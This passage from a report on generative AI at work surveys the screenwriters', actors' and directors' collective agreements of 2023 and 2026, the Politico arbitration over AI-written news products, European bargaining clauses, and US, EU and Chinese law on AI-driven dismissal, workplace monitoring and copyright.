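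The researchers also want companies to preserve teamwork even where one person with AI could do a team's work, because colleagues teach one another and build trust. They suggest that employers plant random errors in AI output and reward staff who catch them, which would encourage people to check the output carefully. Managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment often failed to do so. But planted errors are also a new form of surveillance, and staff are more likely to accept them if they helped decide how the test works and what happens to someone who misses an error.

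## Collective agreements on generative AI

A collective agreement is harder to change than a chief executive's memo about AI, because it is a binding contract on pay and conditions between a union and one or more employers. If the union believes that an employer has broken it, it can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both sides have agreed to accept. Collective agreements are therefore the best evidence of which expectations professionals have turned into enforceable rights. Much of that evidence comes from unions that can stop production, so it is closer to the most that workers can win than to what a typical office worker has. Only 11.2% of US workers are unionised, according to Allwork.Space, and a freelancer on Upwork has no employer to bargain with.

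### What screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The studios and streaming services bargain together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). John Rogers, who co-chairs the WGA's AI committee, said in the union's magazine, *Written By*, that the studios had at first refused to negotiate over AI protections. DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023) summarises the rules they eventually accepted for a three-year term.

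The agreement's central rule is that AI cannot be a "writer" and that text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories, outlines and scripts that studios buy. AI text is also not source material, meaning an existing work, such as a novel, on which a writer bases a script. Without these definitions, a studio that hired a writer to repair a screenplay drafted by a language model could treat the draft as an existing script, pay the lower fee for a rewrite and give the writer a lesser credit. Under the agreement, the studio cannot use the AI draft to reduce the writer's fee, credit or separated rights. Separated rights are rights that the author of an original story keeps, and they bring payments for sequels, among other things.

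In film and television, credit also determines writers' residuals, which are payments for reuse. When a cable channel first shows certain dramas, for example, the story writer has traditionally received 25% of the fee and the scriptwriter 75%. A studio that could credit the story to a machine might keep the 25%. Since 2026, a television writer credited only for the script receives the whole residual if no other writer has a story credit, and a machine cannot be that other writer. The WGA lists this change under residuals rather than AI, but it also prevents a studio from keeping the story writer's share by crediting a machine.

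The other 2023 rules cover how the tools are used. A company must tell a writer if any material it gives them contains AI-generated text. Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies, but the company cannot require them to. Meta and the Chinese medical-device company, by contrast, pressured staff to use AI. A studio can still prefer to hire writers who volunteer to use AI, which limits the right to refuse.

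The union and the studios did not settle whether a studio may train AI on writers' scripts. The union reserved the right to argue that the agreement or the law forbids it, and the studios reserved their own rights. Both sides agreed to meet at least twice a year, if the union asked, to discuss how the studios use AI.

The union has since met every major studio individually. Before the 2026 negotiations, it reported in *Written By* that it had seen no evidence of studios using AI to generate scripts or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material. But the union depends largely on what studios disclose and what writers report, and a writer who secretly uses a chatbot has no reason to report it. The union has also had to respond to uses that the negotiators did not list. For example, it advises writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom, because a transcript gives the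 studio a free written version of the idea.

### What the 2026 agreement adds

WGA (2026) published the text of the next agreement, a memorandum dated 4 April. It keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds a duty to notify the union about some licences for AI training. The duty applies only if all of the following are true:

1. A company has granted a licence to a firm with which it is not affiliated.
2. The company receives compensation for the licence.
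3. The licence allows the firm to train a generative AI system on material that the agreement covers.
4. The system is commercially available to the public, and the purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

The company must then notify the union in writing and, if the union asks, meet it to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". A confidentiality agreement may cover both the meeting and what the union learns in it.

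The agreement therefore sets no payment for writers and does not ban training. A studio that trains its own model on its scripts, or passes them to a sister company, has no duty under this clause to tell the union. The text sets no deadline for the notice and does not require a studio to wait for the union before signing. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* describes the clause more generously, as requiring a studio to meet the union if it plans to license writers' work and allowing the union to negotiate compensation. The union can ask for money at the meeting, but the company only has to discuss it.

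According to people familiar with the talks, the studios did not want to fix a price for AI licences because none was about to sign one. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. Without any deals, the two sides had no market price to argue over. But such licences could become valuable well before the agreement expires on 1 May 2030, and neither side can give notice to negotiate a new one until 90 days before then. Hollywood agreements had lasted three years for decades, but the studios had pushed for a fourth to make planning more predictable.

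The union used most of its bargaining power on health insurance. Its health fund had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years, because studios were making fewer films and series while medical costs kept rising. The studios agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more over four years. In return, writers accepted smaller pay rises and higher medical costs. The annual out-of-pocket limit for in-network treatment rises from $1,000 to $2,500 per person. In July 2027, the annual earnings needed to qualify for cover rise to $53,773, so a writer who earns $50,000 and qualifies now will no longer do so.

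| Increase in most minimum pay rates | 2023 agreement | 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, year by year | 5%, 4%, 3.5% | 1.5%, 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Writers, compounded | 13.0% over three years | 10.9% over four years |
| Actors, year by year | 7%, 4%, 3.5% | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Actors, compounded | 15.2% over three years | 12.6% over four years |

The writers' minimum rates rose by about 4.2% a year under the first agreement and will rise by about 2.6% a year under the second. Members still ratified the second agreement by 4,282 votes to 456 (90.38% in favour), according to WGA (2026). Negotiations for it took three weeks.

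### Actors and their digital doubles

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, faces a different problem from the writers, because AI can copy a particular actor's face and voice as well as compete with actors in general. Its agreements distinguish a digital replica, which imitates a real performer, from a "synthetic", a character that generative AI creates without copying anyone recognisable. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress who caused an outcry in Hollywood in 2025, is a synthetic.

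The 2023 agreement already required producers to get performers' consent for most uses of a replica, and to notify the union and bargain with it before using a synthetic. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main changes:

| | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Producers also state that they do not intend to use one unless it adds "significant additional value" |
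| Scanning an actor to make a replica | Consent | Consent, and the producer must have a business reason it can explain |
| Using a replica the producer did not make | Consent, with the fee left to negotiation | Consent, at least the minimum daily rate, and residuals where a person would get them |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
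| Using a replica during a strike | No specific protection | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |

The strike rule protects actors' bargaining power as well as their image, because a producer who could finish a film with replicas during a strike would have less need to settle on pay. The scanning rule is weaker, because a producer must have a reason to scan an actor but does not have to volunteer it when hiring.

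According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, a producer who wants to use a synthetic has to show that it adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Nobody has defined "significant value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the test leaves little room for synthetics, because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can, and the actor behind it has to consent and be paid. His argument holds if "value" means what the audience sees. If an arbitrator also counts a lower budget as value, the exception could become very wide, since a synthetic that needs no fee will often be cheaper than a replica.

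The union can take a breach to arbitration and ask for more than the fee that a human actor would have earned. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000, so the producer saves $45,000 by breaking the rule. If the union detects and wins half of such cases and damages cannot exceed the actor's fee, the producer pays $25,000 in damages on average and still comes out ahead. Damages would have to exceed $90,000 to remove the incentive, an award that the agreement permits but does not guarantee.

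In exchange, the actors accepted a four-year term and annual rises of 3%, compared with the 7% that began the 2023 agreement, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The studios agreed to put more into the pension and health plans and to raise the streaming bonus they pay into a fund for actors. The union had also wanted more productions to qualify for that bonus, but settled for a larger payment from those that do. Members approved the agreement by 91.42% on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of those eligible voted in favour. The low turnout may reflect contentment or indifference, and it makes the result a weaker sign of support than the approval percentage alone suggests.

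Directors reached a similar agreement weeks later. The Directors Guild of America (DGA, 2026) reports that it renewed a 2023 commitment that a person must do its members' work, gained control for directors over AI-generated footage, and won a new employer-funded training programme. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up the rule on control as "footage is footage", meaning that the director has the same rights whether a camera or a computer produced the shot. This protects the director's authority but does not help the camera crew when a computer makes the shot. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* adds that the directors, like the writers and actors, won more transparency about licences to train commercial AI. The three concessions are much the same, and at least the writers' and actors' versions share the wording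 "remuneration, if any".

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes similar protections in later entertainment agreements for animation, sound recordings and video games. Consent clauses for digital replicas suit people with a recognisable face or voice, but animators and game artists need a different kind of protection because an image generator can do their drawing without imitating anyone in particular.

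### The Politico arbitration

Newsroom agreements usually cover journalists' work and the accuracy of what the employer publishes. The best-documented test of one took place at Politico, a news organisation that covers American politics and belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists ratified their first contract in 2024. The contract required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used for newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

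Politico introduced two products without following these steps. "Live Summaries" published AI-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, without human editing. Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' articles, and no editor checked the reports. The union filed its first complaints in August 2024. On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that both products broke the contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

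Politico had given no notice and had not bargained over either product. The arbitrator also found uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports. He wrote that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match human accuracy and reliability. A better model with an editor could meet the standard on accuracy, but Politico would still have to give notice and bargain.

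Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, and that the media business was changing and "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The ruling left the remedy to further talks. In 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*. The union reported no compensation for the journalists.

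The case shows that enforcing a clause about procedure can lead to the removal of a product. It took 15 months to get from the first complaint to the ruling, and longer to agree on a remedy, whereas the summaries had launched without any negotiation. The ruling binds only Politico and its union, though other newsrooms with similar clauses can cite it. Winning the dispute did not necessarily protect jobs. The union said it represented over 270 Politico journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the remedy. If both figures are accurate, the group shrank by about a sixth within months. The union did not explain the difference, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

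The number of newsroom contracts that mention AI is growing quickly. NewsGuild, which represents Politico's journalists, counted more than three dozen in May 2025. Tsipursky (2026), in *Union contracts are becoming HR’s AI governance playbook*, cites an Axios count of 85 to 90 in July 2026. These totals include any contract with AI language, whether it only promises discussion or, like Politico's, requires 60 days' notice.

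### Which clauses are common

The Hollywood and Politico cases attract attention partly because they are unusual. In *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues analysed 30 European agreements that mention AI or algorithmic management (software that takes over managers' functions). The agreements were in force from 2018 to 2023, and 15 were Spanish and eight German.

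| Subject of the clause | Agreements, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Training in new AI tools | 22 |
| Involving employees or the union when technology is introduced | 18 |
| Working time and the right to disconnect | 14 |
| Respect for data protection law | 12 |
| Involving employees or the union in data protection | 11 |
| Monitoring and surveillance | 3 |
| Recruitment, organisation of work and appraisal | 1 |

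The sample consists of agreements the researchers could find, and nearly all predate the wide use of generative AI. Still, the pattern is plausible, because training and consultation cost an employer fairly little and leave it free to decide. Only one agreement dealt with AI in recruitment, the organisation of work or appraisal, where the software could directly affect someone's career.

The researchers' categories do not include consent, extra pay or bans. They also asked union officials which subjects their agreements covered, and got 176 answers in all. Five concerned AI's effect on the number of jobs or the need for a social plan (a negotiated package for people who lose their jobs). Seven concerned the right to overturn an automated decision, although this was among the rights that unions without such a clause most wanted.

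In a 2023 survey of union officials, 69% of the 90 who answered said that they had no agreement on AI, 20% said that they had one, and the rest did not know. The most common explanations for not having one were that bargaining on AI had only just begun and that other matters were more urgent. Seven officials said that the employer had refused to discuss it. The share with an agreement has probably grown since the survey.

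Notice also appears to be the usual starting point in the United States. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports an early 2025 survey of 1,634 union members, 38% of whom said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management. The most common was a duty to notify workers, which 23% reported, while 18% reported a duty to explain how the employer would use the data and 12% a right to correct it. Another 42% did not know what their contract contained, so they were unlikely to notice a breach. The survey did not cover generative AI specifically, so a lorry driver's clause on cameras would count but a journalist's clause on AI-written articles would not.

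Strong bargaining tactics seem to help. Members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause if their union had prepared to strike or had invited them to the negotiations. Those who reported a clause were also more likely to say that they had meaningful input into technology at work. Both results are correlations, and members who take an interest in their union may know its contract better. In support of this, 51% of members with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025, although AI had become a much bigger issue by then.

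Kresge (2025), in *Negotiating Tech*, read the contracts instead of relying on people's memory of them. Her inventory contains technology clauses from more than 175 US agreements, out of over 500 she reviewed. That share, about a third, cannot be generalized to all contracts because the collection is not a random sample. Many of the clauses concern older technology.

These sources suggest that the most common clauses cover notice, consultation and training. Consent requirements are well established mainly for actors' replicas, and pay for AI use is rare. Agreements in film and some newsrooms limit the replacement of people, but these limits usually have exceptions or depend on further bargaining. Outright bans on AI are even rarer, and none of the agreements described here contains a general one.

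### European agreements above the level of the workplace

In parts of Europe, unions and employers' federations agree on rules for a whole industry or country, and companies fill in the details. Norway's 2018–2021 basic agreement between its main employers' and union confederations covers the use of AI at work. It requires sound methods, the involvement of employee representatives and steps to prevent bias. Employers must discuss monitoring with union representatives in advance, explain its purpose and review it regularly. If a company and its staff cannot agree, each side can take the case to its national organisation.

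Finland's 2023 agreement for salaried employees in information technology set up a working group on how AI and other technologies would affect their work and the expertise they need. Belgium's banking and insurance industries have discussed using existing training funds for AI, and could build on an older agreement that requires written information and consultation when new technology has significant effects on jobs. These arrangements let staff take part in discussions about AI without first having to strike, though they don't guarantee anyone a particular job.

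German companies also have works councils, which employees elect and which can sign binding agreements with the employer. These works agreements are legally distinct from a union's collective agreements but serve a similar purpose. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, IBM in Germany signed one on the introduction and use of AI across the whole group, including its office staff. Brunnerová and colleagues single it out for its extensive rules on many AI topics.

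### How the clauses match what professionals expect

The five expectations that bear most directly on generative AI have not fared equally well in bargaining.

| Expectation | Strongest clauses | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion over the work | Studios cannot make writers use AI; directors control AI footage | Writers need the studio's consent to use it |
| Credit | AI text cannot reduce a screenwriter's credit | Writers get notice of some AI licences but no veto |
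| Training that leads to promotion | European training clauses; the directors' skills programme | Learning to use AI does not create a junior post |
| A share in the gains | Minimum pay and residuals for some actors' replicas | No set payment for training AI on scripts or performances |
| Security | Limits on synthetic performers; notice before new newsroom tools | Exceptions, and no general promise of employment |

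Credit and discretion have the clearest rules, at least in Hollywood. Employers can concede both without promising to spend money or keep anyone on, although credit rules do raise writers' fees. Film contracts also covered credit long before AI, so the writers' union only had to add a definition to an existing system. Copywriters and analysts have no such system, and a union seeking similar protection for them would first have to establish who is entitled to credit for a campaign or a report.

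Training clauses are common, but most aim to teach people new tools. The writers' agreement comes closer to offering a career path, because it requires the studios to help fund a programme that teaches television writers to become showrunners, the people who run a series. The programme dates from 2004, and the 2026 agreement raises the annual funding from $250,000 to $275,000. For juniors, it may be more useful than a course on prompting, because it teaches them production, budgets and management.

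Some of the strongest protection for jobs comes from a clause that does not mention AI. The 2023 writers' agreement requires most television series to hire at least three experienced writer-producers, with additional writers depending on the number of episodes. If AI allowed one person to do the work of three, the studio would still have to employ three. The rule does not apply when a single writer or writing team writes every episode, and AI could make that arrangement practical for more series, especially if the writer has the studio's consent to use it. The rule also covers only series that a studio makes, so it could not prevent the fall in commissions that depleted the writers' health fund.

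Of workers' expectations about AI, a share in the gains has the least support in these agreements. The actors' rule on replicas sets a price for using one person's likeness, but no clause gives staff a fraction of the money that AI saves. Unions instead ask for higher pay, pensions or health contributions, which employees receive whether or not the software works. That may be sensible when nobody can measure the saving, but it makes the pay in an agreement a poor guide to who captures the gains from AI.

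An industry-wide agreement can also deal with a problem that a single employer cannot. If each firm profits by automating while the others hold back, as in the model of the AI layoff trap, a rule that binds all the major studios removes part of that advantage. Producers outside the agreement keep it, as do those working in new formats with looser terms. The 2026 actors' agreement, for example, provides only for talks if the studios start making short vertical dramas for phones on more than an experimental scale. Until then, such dramas fall under older rules with negotiable rates.

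### Why managers have almost no such clauses

American law denies most managers the right to bargain collectively. The National Labor Relations Act governs unions in most private companies, and since 1947 it has not protected supervisors. It defines them as people with authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or direct other employees, among other powers, if they use independent judgement. In 1974, in NLRB v. Bell Aerospace, the Supreme Court confirmed that the Act also excludes managerial employees, who make and carry out the employer's policies. A supervisor may join a union, but the employer has no duty to bargain with it on the supervisor's behalf.

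The exclusion of managers rests on the idea that an employer is entitled to the loyalty of the people who represent it. A manager who appraises staff and applies their contract would have divided interests if she belonged to the same union. Managers may also feel less need for a union, since they usually earn more than their staff and can negotiate for themselves. But when Amazon cuts layers of management or Meta puts 50 people under one manager, the managers affected normally have no union that can demand notice or a severance package.

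The film directors' agreements show that the law does not rule out AI clauses for people who manage others. According to the Directors Guild of America, these agreements also cover assistant directors and unit production managers, who organise the crew, the schedule and the budget. Employers can choose to bargain over people whom the National Labor Relations Act does not protect, and the studios have done so for decades. The commitment that a person must continue to do this work is probably the closest any major American agreement comes to an AI clause for managers. The studios had good reason to accept the arrangement, because a film cannot proceed without these people and their union can shut it down, a power that corporate middle managers rarely have.

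Some clauses help managers indirectly. A newsroom contract that requires human oversight of AI, for example, creates work that often goes to an editor the contract does not cover. A union member who supervises AI agents does not lose the right to bargain for that reason, because the National Labor Relations Act counts only authority over other employees. A team leader who lacked the right to union representation may therefore gain it if the company makes them a specialist who directs software.

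Under German law, works councils represent all employees except a small number of senior executives, so they cover most middle managers. A team leader at IBM in Germany can therefore probably rely on the group's works agreement on AI, while an American counterpart has only the company's policies and an individual contract.

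## Law: replacing, monitoring and crediting professionals

Analysts and middle managers without a union still have the rights that statutes and courts give every employee. How much those rights protect them depends mainly on the country, because American, European and Chinese law differ on when an employer may end a job. Much of the law written to address AI takes effect only in 2027, so disputes have mostly depended on older rules.

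### Dismissal because AI can do the job

Most American employees work "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An agency can therefore replace its copywriters with a language model without having to justify the decision. Dismissed staff can sue over discrimination or a broken individual contract, but not over the replacement itself. Only Montana generally requires employers to have good cause for dismissal once probation ends.

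American law requires notice of large layoffs, and New York and California have added disclosures about automation. The thresholds below come from SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* and the enacted text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

| | Employers covered | Smallest layoff covered | Notice | Disclosure about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law | 100 or more employees | 50 people at one site | 60 days | None |
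| New York | 50 or more employees | 25 people | 90 days | Whether automation contributed, and which technology |
| California, from 2027 | Sites with 75 or more people | 50 people within 30 days | 60 days | Which jobs and functions AI replaces, and what type of AI |

In March 2025, New York's labour department added a checkbox to its layoff notice form asking whether AI or automation was a cause. A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed either, according to the National Law Review. Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs attributed to AI covers the whole country and a longer period, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But a company that tells investors how much AI has improved its efficiency may well prefer not to tell the state, or the staff it is laying off, that software replaced them.

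California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's version on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that unions sponsored it and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. An employer that gives no notice faces a civil penalty of up to $500 a day. The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) would also have given displaced workers at larger employers first claim on other posts, and made employers report when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped both requirements and instead told the state's employment department to report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The final law therefore does not cover the drop in junior hiring that Hosseini and Lichtinger found. It also excludes people hired only for the length of a film or broadcasting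 project.

Congress has not passed a law requiring employers to report AI-related layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report such layoffs to the Department of Labor, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2025). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, including this one. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's selective AI tracker (2026) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images.

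European employers need a reason to dismiss someone, and replacing their work with AI can be one. British law treats a dismissal as redundancy when the business needs fewer employees for work of a particular kind, which closely fits replacement by AI. The employer must still consult staff, select fairly and look for other posts. In Germany, staff in workplaces with more than ten employees gain protection against dismissal after six months. The employer must then show that the work has gone and that no other suitable post exists, including one the employee could fill after reasonable retraining. If it keeps three copywriters out of four, it must decide whom to keep mainly by length of service, age, dependants and disability, with an exception for people whose skills the business particularly needs. Employers will probably try to use that exception to keep the people who work best with AI.

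European employees enforce these rules themselves, in labour courts or tribunals, and have done so through decades of ordinary automation. In 2019 a court in Las Palmas ruled that a tourism company had unfairly dismissed an office worker after a software robot took over the work, because wanting to cut labour costs did not justify the dismissal. Other courts need not follow this first-instance ruling. EU law also requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026) extends an existing support fund to workers who face imminent job loss in a restructuring, but it does not make dismissal harder.

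Chinese courts and arbitrators have ruled most directly on whether an employer can dismiss a worker because AI has taken over the job. A technology company in Hangzhou hired a man surnamed Zhou in 2022 to check the output of language models, for 25,000 yuan a month. When models took over the checking, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan, and when he refused, it dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan. An arbitration panel found the dismissal unlawful, and a district court and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court agreed, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances", such as a relocation or a merger. The court held that replacing Zhou with AI was not such a change, and that a post with a 40% pay cut was not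 a reasonable reassignment. Jungco's *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (2026) puts the award at more than 260,000 yuan, presumably on top of the company's offer.

An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached the same result for a map-data collector, reasoning that the company had adopted AI by choice and could not pass the risk on to its staff. These decisions do not forbid replacing people with AI. An employer can still retrain someone, offer a comparable post or negotiate a severance payment, and the same statute allows mass layoffs after major technological innovation if changing people's contracts has not been enough. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case as a "typical example", which guides other Chinese judges without binding them. At the time, companies were carrying out a state-directed push to adopt AI (Fortune, 2026), so it is uncertain how consistently lower courts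 will follow the example.

### AI that assesses or directs staff

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates software according to the risk its use creates, and it lists employment as a high-risk category. This category covers systems for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating staff. Such systems can appreciably affect people's careers and livelihoods, which is the reason given in *Recital 57*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

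The European Commission has published examples of which systems are high-risk. A law firm's system is high-risk if it scores associates on billed hours, speed, responsiveness to emails and voluntary activities, and uses the score to allocate client work. So is a platform's tool that ranks self-employed people for customers, which seems to include rankings on freelance marketplaces. Software that schedules interviews or books desks is not high-risk, and neither is a training program that gives feedback only to the employee. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, an account of the Commission's draft guidelines, keeping a manager in charge does not by itself change the classification.

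A general chatbot falls outside the category until someone gives it such a purpose. An employer that turns one into an appraisal tool can take on the considerably heavier duties of the system's provider as well as those of its user.

The Act requires an employer that deploys a high-risk system to assign trained people to oversee it and to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers beforehand. It does not require the employer to consult them or get their consent, but *Recital 92*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, confirms that the Act leaves national consultation rights in place. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied these provisions, criticises the Act for regulating AI at work as a product safety issue, which does little to address the employer's greater power.

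These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will cover a system that a private employer was already using before that date only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys appraisal software in 2027 could therefore avoid them for years. National authorities will enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Employees can complain to those authorities, but the Act gives them no claim for damages.

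Two other European rules already apply. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by automated processing. Uber drivers have used this right, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that the company had dismissed several of them by largely automated means because human involvement was little more than symbolic. The same argument could apply to a manager who approves a language model's low grades without reading the employee's work.

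In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology capable of monitoring staff behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021 works councils have also had the right to an outside expert when they assess AI. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg let an employer permit ChatGPT without its works council's agreement, because staff used private accounts whose data the employer could not see. An assistant that records every query under the employee's name, like the one at the Chinese medical-device company, would almost certainly need agreement.

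From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee (GovBuddy, 2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive a written notice and, on request, a description of the data used. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it complied. The law defines an employee as anyone an employer employs, so it protects managers as well as their staff. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it would have required notices even for simple scheduling tools, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

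The duty to corroborate may prove weak. A reviewer may use the same data that produced the score, so a manager could confirm a poor rating by looking at the figures behind it. Wiles and colleagues also found that managers miss many errors when they check documents. The penalty is $500 per violation, or $50,000 for 100 dismissals with one violation each, which is a small sum for a large company. An earlier draft in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The final law also leaves out hiring, pay and promotion, where AI that grades too leniently or inconsistently could harm a career as much.

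Colorado's law is broader. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those on employment, and requires notice beforehand and disclosures afterward, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law* (2026). It replaces a stricter 2024 act that never took effect, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and workers can complain to the state's human rights department.

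So far, Americans have mostly challenged such software under ordinary discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools rejected him because of his age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

Two of the laws Newsom signed in September also limit AI's role in California's licensed professions. One lets doctors use their own judgement when AI tools are used in patient care, and the other bars lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Copywriters and designers have no licensing body that could enforce a similar rule.

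### Ownership, credit and training data

American copyright law treats whatever employees create within the scope of their job as a "work made for hire", which makes the employer its legal author and owner from the start. Freelancers own their work unless they transfer it in a signed contract, or unless it falls into one of nine listed categories, such as part of a film, and both sides agree in writing to treat it as made for hire. In Germany the person who made the work always remains its author, and the employer receives rights to use it.

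Ownership and credit are separate matters. American law gives employees no general right to a by-line, so credit depends on custom, individual contracts or union agreements such as the screenwriters'. German authors, including employees, have a legal right to recognition, although an employment contract or the custom of the trade can limit when the employer must name them.

US copyright also requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author and himself as the owner, partly on the theory that the system had made it for hire. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2026. The US Copyright Office applies the rule case by case. In 2023 it protected the text and arrangement of a comic book, but not the individual images its author had generated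 with Midjourney. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author, but that a person's own changes and creative arrangement can still be protected. Some other countries are less strict. British law protects some computer-generated works for 50 years, and a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI image in 2023 because of the choices its user had made.

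The American rule gives employers a reason to keep human writers and artists, because they can't stop competitors from copying work that has no human author. If an illustrator charges $8,000 for a set of characters and an image generator costs $200, hiring the illustrator pays off when the exclusive right to the characters is worth more than $7,800. It would easily be worth that to a film studio or a toy company. A shop that needs 300 product descriptions would gain little from exclusive rights to them, because few competitors want to copy them. An internal market analysis needs no copyright as long as it stays secret.

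Even where employers need exclusive rights, the human-authorship rule may save only a few jobs. One editor who substantially reworks AI drafts can add enough human authorship for copyright to cover the edited parts, and trademark law can protect a mascot whether a person or an AI drew it. But the rule gives employers a reason to find out how their staff work, because anyone registering a copyright in the United States must disclose AI content that is more than trivial. A writer who hides a chatbot's help could leave the employer with an inaccurate registration and a weaker case against a copier.

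American employees have little power to object when their employer trains AI on their work, because the employer owns the copyright. Freelancers and authors who kept their copyright are in a stronger position, though how strong is still in dispute. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay the copyright owners $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, but anyone who had written one of those books as an employee would have no claim to the money.

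EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining, but the employer usually controls that choice for work done on the job. Under data protection law, an employee can object to the use of personal data such as emails or voice recordings, though the employer can override the objection by showing compelling grounds. Such objections are largely untested for AI training on office documents. German authors could also argue that the rights their employers received years ago did not include AI training, but the courts have not settled the question.

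People have clearer protection for their voice and appearance than for their writing style. Since 2025, California has made a contract clause allowing a digital replica unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done, the contract does not describe its uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. Copyright does not protect style, so a copywriter who leaves has no comparable way to stop a former employer from training a model to write as she did. According to the Hangzhou government's account, a company in Shandong reportedly used an AI replica of a former employee to carry on his tasks. Wang Tianyu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that such experiments raise basic questions about the extent of a person's rights over their own identity.
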